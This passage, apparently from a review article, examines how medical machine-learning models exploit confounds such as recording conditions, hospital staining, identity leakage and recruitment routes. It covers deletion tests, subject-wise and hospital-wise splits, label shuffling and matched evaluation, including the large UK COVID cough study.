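The first-second results also need careful interpretation. Jouaiti and Ma treat a good score on the first second of a recording as a warning sign, which is reasonable for TORGO and DAIC-WoZ, where about 85% of recordings contain no speech in that second. But only 10% of Neurovoz recordings start with a silent second, so a model that scores well there may have had enough of the patient's voice to detect the disease.

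Jouaiti and Ma say they have neither shown that all the performance comes from confounding nor identified the cues. They also used only one simple type of classifier, while published models score higher on several of these collections (for example, 0.98 on TORGO and 0.92 on MDVR-KCL). Their study can show that the data contain cues, but it did not test whether those published models depend on them.

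### Disease in the pauses

A silence test is valid only if the silence contains no sign of the disease. Dysarthria affects the muscles used for breathing as well as those used for speech, and a microphone can pick up breaths. The length of pauses might also be informative. Liu and colleagues and Jouaiti and Ma removed most of the information about pause length by joining all the silent pieces end to end. Shorter pauses still put the joins closer together, so some of that information could remain.

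Speech-detection software also makes mistakes, and it may make more of them with patients. *Interpretable Deep Learning Model for the Detection and Reconstruction of Dysarthric Speech* (2019) reported only 85% accuracy in detecting unvoiced periods, and described silence removal as very inaccurate for speakers who are hard to understand. Jouaiti and Ma started from a threshold of 0.8 rather than the software's default of 0.5. These diseases make speech faint or slurred, and a stricter threshold classifies more of that speech as silence.

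Some of the studies can rule out breathing or leftover speech as the explanation for their silence results better than others. In the Spanish Alzheimer's recordings, a person had marked the speech by hand, counting coughs, laughs and sounds like "um" as speech, and the non-speech results were very similar to those obtained when software separated the speech. In the Pitt corpus, removing steady noise and evening out the volume eliminated the effect, even though breaths are not steady noise. Silence from the Mandarin-speaking patients was also uninformative, but it should have been informative if Alzheimer's disease were readily audible in pauses. Jouaiti and Ma describe no comparable check for Neurovoz, so breathing or leftover speech could explain its silence scores.

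### Hidden lungs and brain outlines

With images, researchers can cover the organ that should show the disease. Early in the pandemic, most models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays had learned from positive images that all came from one collection. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) blacked out a large square in the center of each X-ray, covering most of the lungs, and trained a network to identify which of four collections the image came from. The AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.999 for every pair of collections. A model could therefore have appeared to detect COVID-19 without using the lungs.

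They then used the same covered images to check whether another way of testing would be fairer. They trained networks to distinguish COVID-19 images from two of the other collections and tested them against the third, which was held out of training. With the lungs hidden, a fair test should give an AUROC of 0.5. When they kept each doctor's uploads together, the results were 0.68, 0.62 and 0.36. The 0.36 came from a collection of children's X-rays, which resembled neither training collection. A score well below 0.5 is as much a sign of a shortcut as one well above it, so even this stricter test did not fully neutralize the differences between sources.

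In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) ran both versions of the deletion test on 93,203 chest X-rays from a Spanish collection. They trained separate models on full images, on images without the lungs and on images with only the lungs. Models trained and tested with a rectangle over the lungs still reached an AUROC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60, so the covered images contained predictive information beyond those three facts.

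For all five conditions tested, the models trained on full images did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs. For pneumonia, pleural effusion and collapsed lung tissue, some of the lungs-only scores were no better than guessing.

Not all of this is evidence of shortcuts. Fluid from an effusion collects around the lungs, where a close-fitting mask may leave it visible, and an enlarged heart is outside the lungs. A close-fitting mask can also reveal the shape of the organ beneath it, so Sourget and colleagues used rectangles as well. The pneumonia results are harder to explain in these ways, because the disease is inside the lungs. When the researchers gradually enlarged the mask, the full-image models stayed above chance for pneumonia until the mask covered the whole image.

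The same procedure gave a more reassuring result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Models trained and tested on photographs without the disc had an AUROC of 0.58, or 0.44 when a rectangle also hid the disc's shape. Models given only the disc reached 0.78, compared with 0.68 for models given the full photograph, so the rest of the image seems to have mostly hurt performance.

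These tests work only if researchers delete the part of the input that shows the disease, which is the difficulty with one study of brain scans. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Pfungst and Clever Hans*, used 990 MRI scans from people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from healthy people of similar age and sex. They removed the skull from each image and then converted every point to black or white. This destroyed the contrast between gray and white matter but kept the shapes, so any signs of disease in the shapes remained. Accuracy was 81.6% on the ordinary scans and 78.1% to 81.6% on the black-and-white ones, depending on the cutoff.

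Tinauer and colleagues call this a Clever Hans effect. The label seems too strong, since Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and doctors already use that shrinkage as a marker. A model that measures it is using a real sign of the disease, even if its makers hoped for something subtler. The accuracy gain from removing the skull, from 71.1% to 81.6% on ordinary scans, is more suspicious. Removing the skull may have helped by taking away distracting detail, but the software that does this also draws an artificial edge around the brain. The experiment cannot separate the effect of that edge from the effect of the shrunken brain's shape.

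### Targets that an image should not reveal

Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained models on knee X-rays from a large US arthritis study to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which the X-rays should not reveal. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes the accuracy as surprising, while *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes it as moderate for the beans. The models used differences in X-ray equipment and markers that identified the clinic. They could also learn the year an X-ray was taken. The researchers had little success correcting for these cues. When they tried to remove one, the models used another.

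Diet is not a perfect negative control, because men and women differ in their drinking habits and in their bones, so a knee image could carry some indirect information about beer drinking. Hill says the problem goes beyond clues to race or gender. Either way, if an ordinary training procedure can produce a model that predicts beer drinking from a knee image, moderate accuracy on a new and unexplained biomarker is poor evidence that the biomarker exists.

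Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, avoided arguments about where the disease is by removing it from the training data. They divided 46,894 normal chest X-rays at random into two halves, altered the contrast or sharpness of one half, and trained networks to tell the halves apart. These networks, which they called shortcut detectives, could learn only about contrast or sharpness, because none of the patients had a visible disease. The researchers then applied the networks to COVID-19 collections. If one of them could separate positive from negative images, the two groups must have differed in contrast or sharpness.

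Zhang and colleagues first checked the detectives on X-rays from one health system, which had collected its positive and negative cases at the same hospitals over the same months. The AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.56. After the researchers added an artificial difference in contrast or sharpness between the groups, the detectives separated them perfectly.

On COVIDx, a popular public collection, the AUROC was 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. A diagnostic model trained on COVIDx had a perfect AUROC on its own test set but only 0.57 to 0.61 on three outside collections. A model trained on the single health system's data scored 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 on the same three collections. The sharpness and contrast tests had flagged the worse training set without using diagnoses from outside collections.

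Zhang and colleagues declared the other three collections free of these shortcuts, but all three had them by the paper's own definition, which was any AUROC significantly different from 0.5. The differences were small, such as an AUROC of 0.56 for contrast in a Spanish set, and are unlikely to matter much.

When models answer written questions about images, researchers can test them by leaving out the image entirely. In *MIRAGE* (2026), leading models kept 70% to 80% of their benchmark accuracy on average when they received no image, and some described the missing image as if it were there. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) attributes this partly to the questions. People usually ask about something that is visible, so a question about the size of a nodule suggests that there is one. Across ten subject areas, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image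 on 46% of the questions, a lenient count because each question gets five attempts. The benefit of adding the image ranged from about 1 to 77 percentage points, so some of these benchmarks test image reading far better than others.

### What each outcome proves

If a model stays accurate after the deletion, the remaining input contains information about the diagnosis. To call that information a shortcut, researchers also need a reason to think that the remaining input contains no signs of the disease itself. The cleaning experiment and the other collections provide good reason to think this about the Pitt recordings, but researchers lack a good reason to think it about the brain outlines.

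The score that remains when the disease is hidden shows how well a model can do with the shortcut alone, but not how much of the original performance depended on the shortcut. In the two-hospital example, a model that combines a lung sign with the type of scanner has an AUROC of about 0.90. A model retrained with the lungs hidden would still reach 0.80 from the scanner type. The lung sign alone would also reach 0.80, so the difference of about 0.10 between the two models greatly understates how informative the lung sign is. To find out what a model can do without the shortcut, researchers have to remove the shortcut or test on patients for whom it is uninformative.

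When accuracy falls to chance, researchers have ruled out only the cues that remained in the stripped input and that their model could learn. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer’s Speech Datasets* warns that differences in recording conditions may be more noticeable during speech than during silence. A microphone that muffles high frequencies, for instance, changes the recording little when nobody is talking. Removing the disease can also remove the shortcut, as when a black rectangle over the lungs hides any chest tube that lies across them. A model that relied entirely on the hidden chest tubes would then drop to chance, just as one that relied on signs of disease in the lungs would.

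## Tests that change how people and hospitals are divided between training and test

Researchers can also leave the recordings intact and change how they divide them between training and test. The choice matters most for phones and wearables, which may record the same person hundreds of times. A record-wise split assigns each recording to the training or test set at random, so most people have recordings in both. A subject-wise split keeps all of a person's recordings in one set. With either kind, researchers usually use cross-validation, repeating the split so that each part of the data serves as the test set once.

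### Four people walking

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with an imaginary test that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Four people each contribute ten recordings, and each person walks at the same speed in all ten.

| Person | Speed (meters per second) | Record-wise prediction | Subject-wise prediction |
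|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1.0 | Healthy | Healthy |
| Parkinson's | 0.6 | Parkinson's | Healthy (wrong) |
| Healthy | 0.4 | Healthy | Parkinson's (wrong) |
| Parkinson's | 0.2 | Parkinson's | Parkinson's |

With a record-wise split, the training data usually include other recordings of the person being classified. The model can reach 100% accuracy by learning that 0.4 means healthy and 0.6 means Parkinson's, because only one person walks at each of those speeds. With a subject-wise split, the training data include no recordings of that person. The best general rule the model can learn is that patients tend to walk more slowly, and a cutoff of 0.5 classifies only two of the four people correctly. A model that copied the diagnosis of the person in the training data with the closest walking speed would get all four wrong.

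Saeb and colleagues then used real data from 30 people who had carried a phone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking, going up stairs, and going down stairs. The model identified the activity from 2.56 seconds of movement data. Its error rate was about 2% with a record-wise split, even when the data came from only two people. With a subject-wise split, the error rate was 27% for two people and 7% to 9% for all 30. The model did better with the record-wise split because its training data included examples of how the people in the test set moved. This is not quite identity confounding, because everyone did all six activities, so recognizing a person does not reveal what they are doing.

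Saeb and colleagues ran a simulation that was closer to diagnosis. Each measurement was mainly the sum of a disease effect, a fixed quirk of the person and noise that changed between recordings. When there were few people, larger quirks greatly increased the subject-wise error but not the record-wise error, because the record-wise split had let the model train on data from nearly everyone. They also tested the models on ten new simulated people to find the true error. The subject-wise estimate was close to the true error, and the record-wise estimate was far too low. The gap narrowed as the number of people grew, but it remained with 32 people.

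They also reviewed 62 published studies that used phones or wearables to predict clinical outcomes. Of these, 28 (45%) used record-wise splits and 34 used subject-wise splits. Among the 47 studies that reported enough to calculate an error rate, the median error was 5.6% with record-wise splits and 13% with subject-wise splits. The studies tackled different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference. Other researchers cited the two groups about equally often.

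### When a subject-wise split is the wrong choice

In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), Max Little objected to the advice in the earlier paper, which he had reviewed for the journal. He argued that recordings can cluster by person and still be statistically independent. In one set of Parkinson's voice data, successive recordings of the same person were almost uncorrelated (0.06 on average), although the values differed greatly between people. A random split of such data gives the training and test sets the same distribution, as the theory of cross-validation assumes, but holding out a whole person does not. The model may then do badly because its training data lacked part of the pattern it needed. In that case, the gap between the two scores would arise because the subject-wise score was too low, not because the record-wise score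 was too high.

Little's argument works for a model that will keep being used on the same people. A diagnostic model will be used on new people, whose recordings will differ from the training data just as a held-out person's do, so a test should include the mismatch he objects to. He is right that a subject-wise score from a small study can underestimate how well the same method would do with more people, but it is still a fairer estimate for the model the researchers have. Saeb and colleagues replied that a record-wise split would let a model diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of a person's nose, and they expected start-ups that used such splits for diagnosis to fail.

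Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, argued that the split should match the model's intended use. If a model will predict how a known patient's condition develops, researchers should split each patient's data by date, training on earlier data and testing on later data. A random split is wrong even here, because the model would train on recordings made after the ones it has to predict. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) supports this distinction with data from intensive care. Records from the same patient were easy to match, but including a patient's earlier records in the training set did not inflate the average score for predicting sepsis when the split was chronological.

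Little's other main point applies to diagnosis too. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a model can detect age instead of disease, and a subject-wise split will not reveal it. *Patient-wise evaluation of sleep-disorder classifiers on the CAP Sleep Database* (2026) found this problem in overnight sleep recordings, a widely used kind of data. Age alone gave a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across categories) of 0.504 for five categories, where guessing would give 0.2. Adding measurements from the recordings raised the balanced accuracy by only 0.067.

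### Shuffling diagnoses between people

A gap between record-wise and subject-wise scores could come from identity confounding, from underfitting or from both. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, devised a test that isolates identity confounding:

1. Split the recordings at random, so that people have recordings in both the training and test sets.
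2. Shuffle the diagnoses between people, but give all of a person's recordings the same new label.
3. Train a model on the shuffled labels and calculate its AUROC on the test set, again using the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat the shuffling and training many times. Chaibub Neto and colleagues did this 1,000 times.

Researchers shuffle the diagnoses among people, so a healthy man may be labeled a patient, but he has the same label in the training and test sets. Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the disease, the model can consistently score above 0.5 only by recognizing people. Researchers then compare these scores with the score from the true diagnoses. If the true diagnoses give a higher score than nearly all the shuffles, the model has also learned something that distinguishes patients from healthy people.

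Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to mPower, a study in which people with and without Parkinson's disease did short tasks on their phones. They started with 11 men who had the disease and 11 of matching age who did not, each with at least 100 recordings. For voice recordings, models trained on shuffled diagnoses had AUROCs centered on 0.95, and the model trained on the true diagnoses scored in the middle of their range. Despite its high score, it did no better than models trained on meaningless labels. For a screen-tapping task, the model trained on the true diagnoses scored higher than most of those trained on shuffled ones, which suggests that the tapping data also contained signs of the disease.

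In larger groups, of up to 240 people for voice and 290 for tapping, the shuffled scores were lower but still above 0.5. Chaibub Neto and colleagues attribute the decline to more people being harder to tell apart. But to get the larger groups, they also lowered the minimum number of recordings per person from 100 to 10, and having fewer recordings of each person probably made recognition harder too.

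These results answer much of Little's objection. Chaibub Neto and colleagues acknowledge that the subject-wise models did underfit, but underfitting cannot explain why record-wise models score so well on shuffled diagnoses. The researchers found the same effect in two older collections of Parkinson's voice recordings, one of which drew on measurements published by Little.

Data can still contain signs of a disease when the true score falls in the middle of the shuffled scores. Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, recorded 1,600 movements as 20 children with autism and 20 without reached for a bottle. A record-wise model identified autism with 100% accuracy, and another model identified the individual child with 100% accuracy. In the shuffling test, the score with the true diagnoses did not differ significantly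 from the scores with shuffled ones (p = 0.17). Yet a subject-wise model reached 75% accuracy, significantly better than guessing. When a model can recognize everyone, its record-wise score is already near the maximum, so real signs of the condition can improve it very little.

The record-wise score was already perfect when Cavallo and colleagues trained on only four children, so adding more could not improve it. The subject-wise score, which depended on the model learning what the children had in common, was no better than guessing with four or ten children, reached 61% with 20, and was still rising at 39.

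The choice of split also affected the quality of the model. Developers usually choose the settings that control how a model learns by keeping those that score best on part of the training data. When Cavallo and colleagues chose the settings with record-wise splits and then tested the model on children it had never seen, accuracy was only 58%, not significantly better than guessing. Settings chosen with subject-wise splits gave the 75%. A team that uses the wrong split during development may therefore discard a better model, even if it runs a proper test at the end.

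### The same inflation in 2025 and 2026

Many recent examples involve electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Researchers often cut each recording into pieces a few seconds long and treat each piece as a separate example. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (Racz and Csukly, 2026) reviewed 95 published studies and found that 41 had allowed pieces from the same person into both the training and test sets. Another common error was to use the test data when choosing which measurements to give the model. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% for analyses with either error and 86% for those with neither.

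Racz and Csukly then ran both splits on three public datasets. In *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (2026), Aggul did the same for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and Parkinson's disease. In *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* (2026), Geethapriya and Pattabiraman compared six types of model on the same children with ADHD. The table shows some of their results. Aggul's figures are balanced accuracies, and the others are ordinary accuracies.

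| Study | Condition and people | Model | Record-wise | Subject-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racz and Csukly | Schizophrenia, 84 adolescents | Image network | 85.3% | 81.3% |
| Racz and Csukly | Schizophrenia, 28 adults | Decision trees | 97.5% | 64.7% |
| Racz and Csukly | Schizophrenia, 77 adults | Large pretrained EEG model | 88.8% | 59.4% |
| Aggul | ADHD, 121 children | Decision trees | 95.6% | 61.0% |
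| Aggul | Parkinson's, 149 adults | Decision trees | 92.0% | 56.2% |
| Geethapriya and Pattabiraman | ADHD, the same 121 children | Support vector machine | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| Geethapriya and Pattabiraman | ADHD, the same 121 children | Convolutional network | 75.2% | 72.7% |

Geethapriya and Pattabiraman conclude that networks trained on raw EEG resist this kind of leakage, while models given measurements of the signal's frequencies do not. That seems too general, because an image network in Racz and Csukly's study lost 28 percentage points on the 28 adults, and the large pretrained model lost 13 to 29 points across the three datasets. The convolutional network for ADHD also performed less well than its accuracy suggests. It wrongly flagged almost half of the pieces from healthy children, and its subject-wise AUROC of 0.72 only matched the support vector machine's.

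Cutting recordings into pieces also makes a study look larger than it is. Aggul had 15,014 pieces of EEG, but they came from only 121 children with and without ADHD, so the best model's balanced accuracy of 73% had a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 80%. His pieces overlapped by half, so a test piece could share part of its signal with a training piece. This may help explain why his record-wise score was higher than any reported by Geethapriya and Pattabiraman, whose pieces did not overlap.

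Leakage can occur even when no person's data is split between the training and test sets. In another experiment, Racz and Csukly averaged each person's measurements into a single example, so nobody could be in both sets. Accuracy was still 7 to 10 points higher when they chose the most informative measurements using everyone's data, including the test data.

Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, showed the mechanism more directly, using EEG from 63 people with and without depression. They trained a classifier only to recognize individuals, then replaced each predicted identity with that person's diagnosis, which gave a perfect AUROC for depression. Models tested on people who were not in their training data still reached about 0.94 to 0.96, so the recordings did differ between the two groups. Depression may explain the difference,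 but a subject-wise split cannot rule out that staff recorded patients and healthy volunteers differently.

The problem extends beyond EEG. In *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* (2025), predictions correlated with the two standard blood pressure readings at 0.59 and 0.63 under a record-wise split, but only at 0.29 to 0.37 under a subject-wise one. In *Machine Learning Frameworks for Wearable-Based Stress Modeling in Naturalistic Settings*, Sharma, Janakiraman and Chen (2026) found that 13 of 28 relevant studies (46%) did not explicitly address leakage. That is close to the 45% that Saeb and colleagues found, although some of the 13 may have avoided leakage without mentioning it.

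### Keeping hospitals whole

A subject-wise split can still put patients from the same hospital in both sets. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of more than 20,000 tumor slide images, has this problem because many hospitals contributed to it. Researchers have used it to train many of the models that predict mutations from the appearance of tissue. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify which hospital supplied a slide. The networks' average AUROC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across six cancer types.

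Differences between the hospitals' patients explain little of this, since a model that used only clinical characteristics, such as age and tumor stage, averaged 0.623. Hospitals prepare, stain and scan tissue differently. Standard methods for evening out the colors lowered the scores, but the average stayed above 0.85 for every method and cancer type.

Because ancestry, tumor stage and other characteristics varied between hospitals, a model could predict them from a hospital's staining. To measure this effect, Howard and colleagues compared ordinary cross-validation with a version that keeps each hospital's slides together. They divided the hospitals into three groups, trained on two and tested on the third. An optimization program chose the groups so that the predicted characteristic was about equally common in each. The balance matched that of ordinary cross-validation exactly for 32 of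 the 58 characteristics.

Keeping hospitals whole lowered the AUROC by an average of 0.069. Of the 56 characteristics that models could predict under ordinary cross-validation, 20 were no longer detectable. The effect varied greatly:

| Characteristic | Ordinary cross-validation | Hospitals kept whole |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
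| *RHOA* mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| *RNF43* mutation, colorectal cancer | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| Mucinous tumor type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Scores mostly held steady for characteristics that pathologists can see under the microscope, such as tumor grade. They also held steady for estrogen receptor status in breast cancer, and for BRAF mutations and MSI in colorectal cancer. This is good evidence that hospital signatures had inflated some of the other results. The evidence is weaker for individual mutations, because some were so rare that chance could have changed their scores considerably.

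Howard and colleagues also looked at slides from the University of Chicago, the only contributor of breast cancer slides whose patients were mostly of African ancestry. Models from ordinary cross-validation wrongly assigned African ancestry to pieces of tissue from patients of European ancestry more often than models trained without Chicago's slides. This is consistent with the models having learned to associate Chicago's staining with African ancestry, but only three of the 20 patients were of European ancestry.

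A score can drop even when the model uses no shortcut. Tumors may differ between hospitals, so a model trained without data from one hospital may lack relevant examples. Little made a similar argument about people. A stable score does not rule out a shortcut, because the test hospitals may have the same confounding as the training hospitals, or the same association between BRAF mutations and MSI.

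### Showing a model only one cancer from a hospital

Training a network to classify cancers can increase the information about hospitals in its internal features. In *Biased data, biased AI* (2023), researchers could identify the source of a TCGA slide with over 86% accuracy using features from a network trained to classify cancer types. Accuracy was 70% using features from a network of the same design trained on non-medical images.

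Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, tested whether networks use a center's staining to classify cancers. They trained networks to distinguish two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, on TCGA slides from several centers. They first excluded one center from training and measured the error rate for each cancer on that center's slides. They then added the center's slides of only one cancer to the training data and repeated the test. A network that learns to associate the center's staining with that cancer should misclassify more of the center's slides of the other cancer.

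Their measure, the Deceptive Signal, is the change in the error rate for the cancer they withheld minus the change for the cancer they added. It can range from −2 to 2, and 0 means that both error rates changed equally. They work through one run with a center called Asterand, in which they added only squamous slides:

| Cancer | Errors with no Asterand slides in training | Errors after adding squamous slides | Change in error rate |
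|---|---|---|---|
| Adenocarcinoma (withheld) | 48 of 256 (19%) | 198 of 256 (77%) | +0.59 |
| Squamous (added) | 149 of 257 (58%) | 2 of 257 (1%) | −0.57 |

The signal is 0.59 − (−0.57), or 1.16 (the paper reports 1.153; the difference is due to rounding). More data from Asterand had made the network much worse at recognizing adenocarcinoma there.

Kheiri and colleagues repeated the experiment with three types of network and different sets of centers, averaging five runs each time. All 30 average signals were positive, and most were between 0.13 and 1.01. The highest, 1.15, seems to be a mistake, since the error rates printed beside it give 0.37. The worked example may also have the two cancers swapped, because it is hard to reconcile with the average signals for the same network and center, which were only 0.13 when squamous slides were added and 1.01 when adenocarcinoma slides were added.

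The main finding, which does not depend on either of these figures, is that the error rate for the withheld cancer rose in all 30 comparisons, by 7 to 57 percentage points. This rise is better evidence of a shortcut than the signal is. Training on a center's squamous slides should help a network recognize squamous cancer there even if it uses no shortcut, and that improvement alone makes the signal positive.

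Even the rise in errors could instead be due to an imbalance between the two cancers in the training data. The slides from the other centers were evenly divided between the cancers, so adding slides of only one made it more common. A network could then predict that cancer more often for slides from every center, whether or not it recognized the center. Testing the same networks on new slides from the other centers would help distinguish the two explanations, because a general bias toward one cancer would increase errors there too.

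## Comparing patients who differ only in the disease

Splitting training and test data by hospital does not help if patients and healthy participants differ in the same way at every hospital, for example in age. To rule out such differences, researchers compare people who are alike in every measurable way except the disease.

In matching, researchers choose people with and without the disease who have the same values of known confounders, such as age and sex. In stratification, they keep everyone but calculate the score separately within each group of similar people. A model that detects only the confounders should then have an AUROC of 0.5, because it cannot tell apart two people of the same age and sex. Researchers can also compare the model with a baseline, a simple model that uses only what a doctor already knows, such as age and symptoms. Two large studies used these methods, one on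 COVID-19 in sound recordings and the other on tumor biomarkers in tissue slides.

### Early claims about coughs

In the spring of 2020, researchers at MIT asked visitors to a website to record a forced cough and answer ten questions. *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings* (Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana, 2020) describes a model developed with recordings from 5,320 people, half of whom reported having COVID-19. Among people who had taken an official test, the model had a sensitivity of 98.5%, a specificity of 94.2% and an AUROC of 0.97. Among people without symptoms, it detected every infection, with a specificity of 83.2%. The researchers proposed using it to screen students, workers and commuters daily at almost no cost.

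They used every infected person in their collection and an equal number of randomly chosen uninfected people, without matching the two groups on age, country or symptoms. Yet they mention that their earlier models could tell a person's sex and native language from a single cough. A model could therefore use information about who is coughing to tell the two groups apart wherever infected and uninfected volunteers came from different populations.

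Pigoli, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning*, found it unclear whether the MIT team, Laguarta and colleagues, had kept the people without symptoms out of the training data. The MIT team says it used only recordings from people who still had symptoms when they recorded, which is hard to reconcile with a result for people who had none. Pigoli and colleagues also criticize another early project for taking its uninfected volunteers from countries with few infections, because a model might then have detected the country rather than the infection.

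Many similar results followed. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) counted 93 papers that had reported evidence by July 2022 that COVID-19 could be detected from sound. Of these, 75 reported an AUROC or F1 score above 0.75, and 44 one above 0.90.

### How recruitment tied symptoms to infection

The UK government commissioned a study to check these claims. Between March 2021 and March 2022, Coppock and colleagues collected usable recordings from 67,842 adults, of whom 23,514 had tested positive on a laboratory PCR test. Each volunteer read a sentence aloud, breathed out sharply three times, coughed once, then coughed three times in a row. The researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance, including which people would be in each test set, so they could not choose the comparison after seeing the results.

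Volunteers came by two routes. Test and Trace was the national testing service, which people mostly used because they had symptoms, and at first the study contacted its users only after a positive result. REACT-1 was a survey that tested a random sample of the population. Pigoli and colleagues, who designed the statistical side of the study, give the numbers for the first 37,018 people:

| | Infected | Not infected |
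|---|---|---|
| Recruited through Test and Trace | 13,035 | 962 |
| Recruited through REACT-1 | 164 | 22,857 |
| With symptoms | 12,753 | 5,548 |
| Without symptoms | 446 | 18,271 |

About 99% of the infected people were recruited through Test and Trace, compared with 4% of the others, so a model that used only the recruitment route would have an AUROC of 0.97. Audio recordings contain indirect evidence of the route, because coughs and blocked noses are audible and were much more common among people from Test and Trace. The median age of the infected people was also 12 years lower than that of the uninfected.

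This is a selection effect like the one in the earlier cough example, and the study's own figures show how large it was. Coppock and colleagues compared their volunteers with an illustrative general population in which 2% of people are infected. Symptoms occur in 65% of the infected people and 20% of the others. Scaled to 10,000 people each, the two groups look like this:

| | Infected, symptoms | Infected, no symptoms | Not infected, symptoms | Not infected, no symptoms |
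|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 130 | 70 | 1,960 | 7,840 |
| Study volunteers | 3,340 | 130 | 1,750 | 4,780 |

The correlation between two yes/no variables is a fraction. The numerator is the number of people with both times the number with neither, minus the product of the other two counts. The denominator is the square root of the product of the four totals (infected, not infected, with symptoms, without symptoms). For the general population, the correlation is (130 × 7,840 − 70 × 1,960) / √(200 × 9,800 × 2,090 × 7,910), or about 0.15. For the volunteers, it is 0.66.

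Selection on symptoms accounts for only part of that increase. About a third of the volunteers were infected, compared with 2% of the population, and this difference alone would raise the correlation to 0.45 if 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people still had symptoms. The rest of the increase occurs because 96% of the infected volunteers and 27% of the others had symptoms.

AUROC is a better measure here because it does not depend on how common the infection is. A single question, "Do you have any symptoms?", has an AUROC of 0.73 in the general population and 0.85 among the volunteers. The study's best audio model, a large pretrained network applied to recordings of the spoken sentence, had an AUROC of 0.846 on a random split, which is no better than the 0.85 from that one question.

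### Matching the volunteers

Coppock and colleagues sorted the people in their test set into strata. People in the same stratum had the same recruitment route, ten-year age band and gender, and gave the same answers about cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, a runny or blocked nose, and whether they had any symptom at all. Within each stratum, the researchers kept equal numbers of infected and uninfected people, choosing at random from the larger group. For example, from a stratum of 40 infected and three uninfected women in their thirties, they would keep three of each.

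The table shows how the sentence model performed on this and the other planned test sets. Apart from the random split, all the results are for a single model.

| Test set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random split | 0.846 |
| Designed to be hard, with unfamiliar languages, ethnic groups and places | 0.800 |
| People who joined after November 29, 2021 | 0.818 |
| Matched | 0.619 |
| Matched, people who joined after November 29, 2021 | 0.621 |

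The score fell only slightly in tests on new places, new groups and a later period. Symptoms still predicted infection in these tests because the volunteers had joined by the same two routes. Only matching removed that link, although many researchers would accept the other tests as demanding validation.

The model might have missed a real sign of infection because symptoms were an easier cue during training. To check this, Coppock and colleagues also trained a model on matched data. Its AUROC was 0.635 on the matched test set and 0.604 on the later one, so matching the training data made little difference.

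That check was incomplete, because they could not match the training data on recruitment route. Their design had put all the infected people from REACT-1 and all the uninfected people from Test and Trace into the test set. In the training data, therefore, every infected person came from Test and Trace and every uninfected person from REACT-1. If anything audible differed between the routes, the model could have reduced its training error by learning that difference. The model might have done better on the matched test if its training data had been more balanced.

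### Audio against a questionnaire

Symptoms help predict infection in real life, but the matched test deliberately removes that information, so Coppock and colleagues also built test sets that resembled the general population. They drew people from their existing test sets so that 65% of the infected and 10%, 20% or 30% of the uninfected had symptoms, and both groups had the same age distribution and ratio of men to women. They then compared the audio model with a simple model that used symptoms and basic personal details, and with a third that used those details, symptoms and audio.

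| Uninfected people with symptoms | Audio | Symptoms and personal details | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.746 | 0.797 | 0.819 |
| 20% | 0.733 | 0.757 | 0.787 |
| 30% | 0.716 | 0.733 | 0.761 |

The audio model did better here than on the matched test, probably because it could again use audible symptoms. The questionnaire did better still, and needed no recording. A much smaller study had found the same pattern three years earlier. *Artificial intelligence enabled preliminary diagnosis for COVID-19 from voice cues and questionnaires* (Shimon, Shafat and colleagues, 2021) reported an average accuracy of 80% from coughs and vowel sounds and 83% from six questions about symptoms.

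The last column does not fully fit the title of the paper by Coppock and colleagues. When 20% of uninfected people had symptoms, adding audio to the questionnaire raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.787, a gain too consistent to be due to chance (p < 0.000000001). The audio model may have detected a real sound of infection. But the paper does not list recruitment route among the characteristics balanced in these test sets, so the model may have added information about how people were recruited.

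Even a real gain of 0.03 might not make a screening program more useful. Coppock and colleagues estimated the benefit of a test as the number of infections it prevents, minus a penalty for each person who has to isolate. In the general population from the earlier table, 2,090 of 10,000 people have symptoms, and 130 of those 2,090 are infected. If everyone with symptoms isolates, and each infected person would otherwise have infected one other person, isolation prevents 130 infections.

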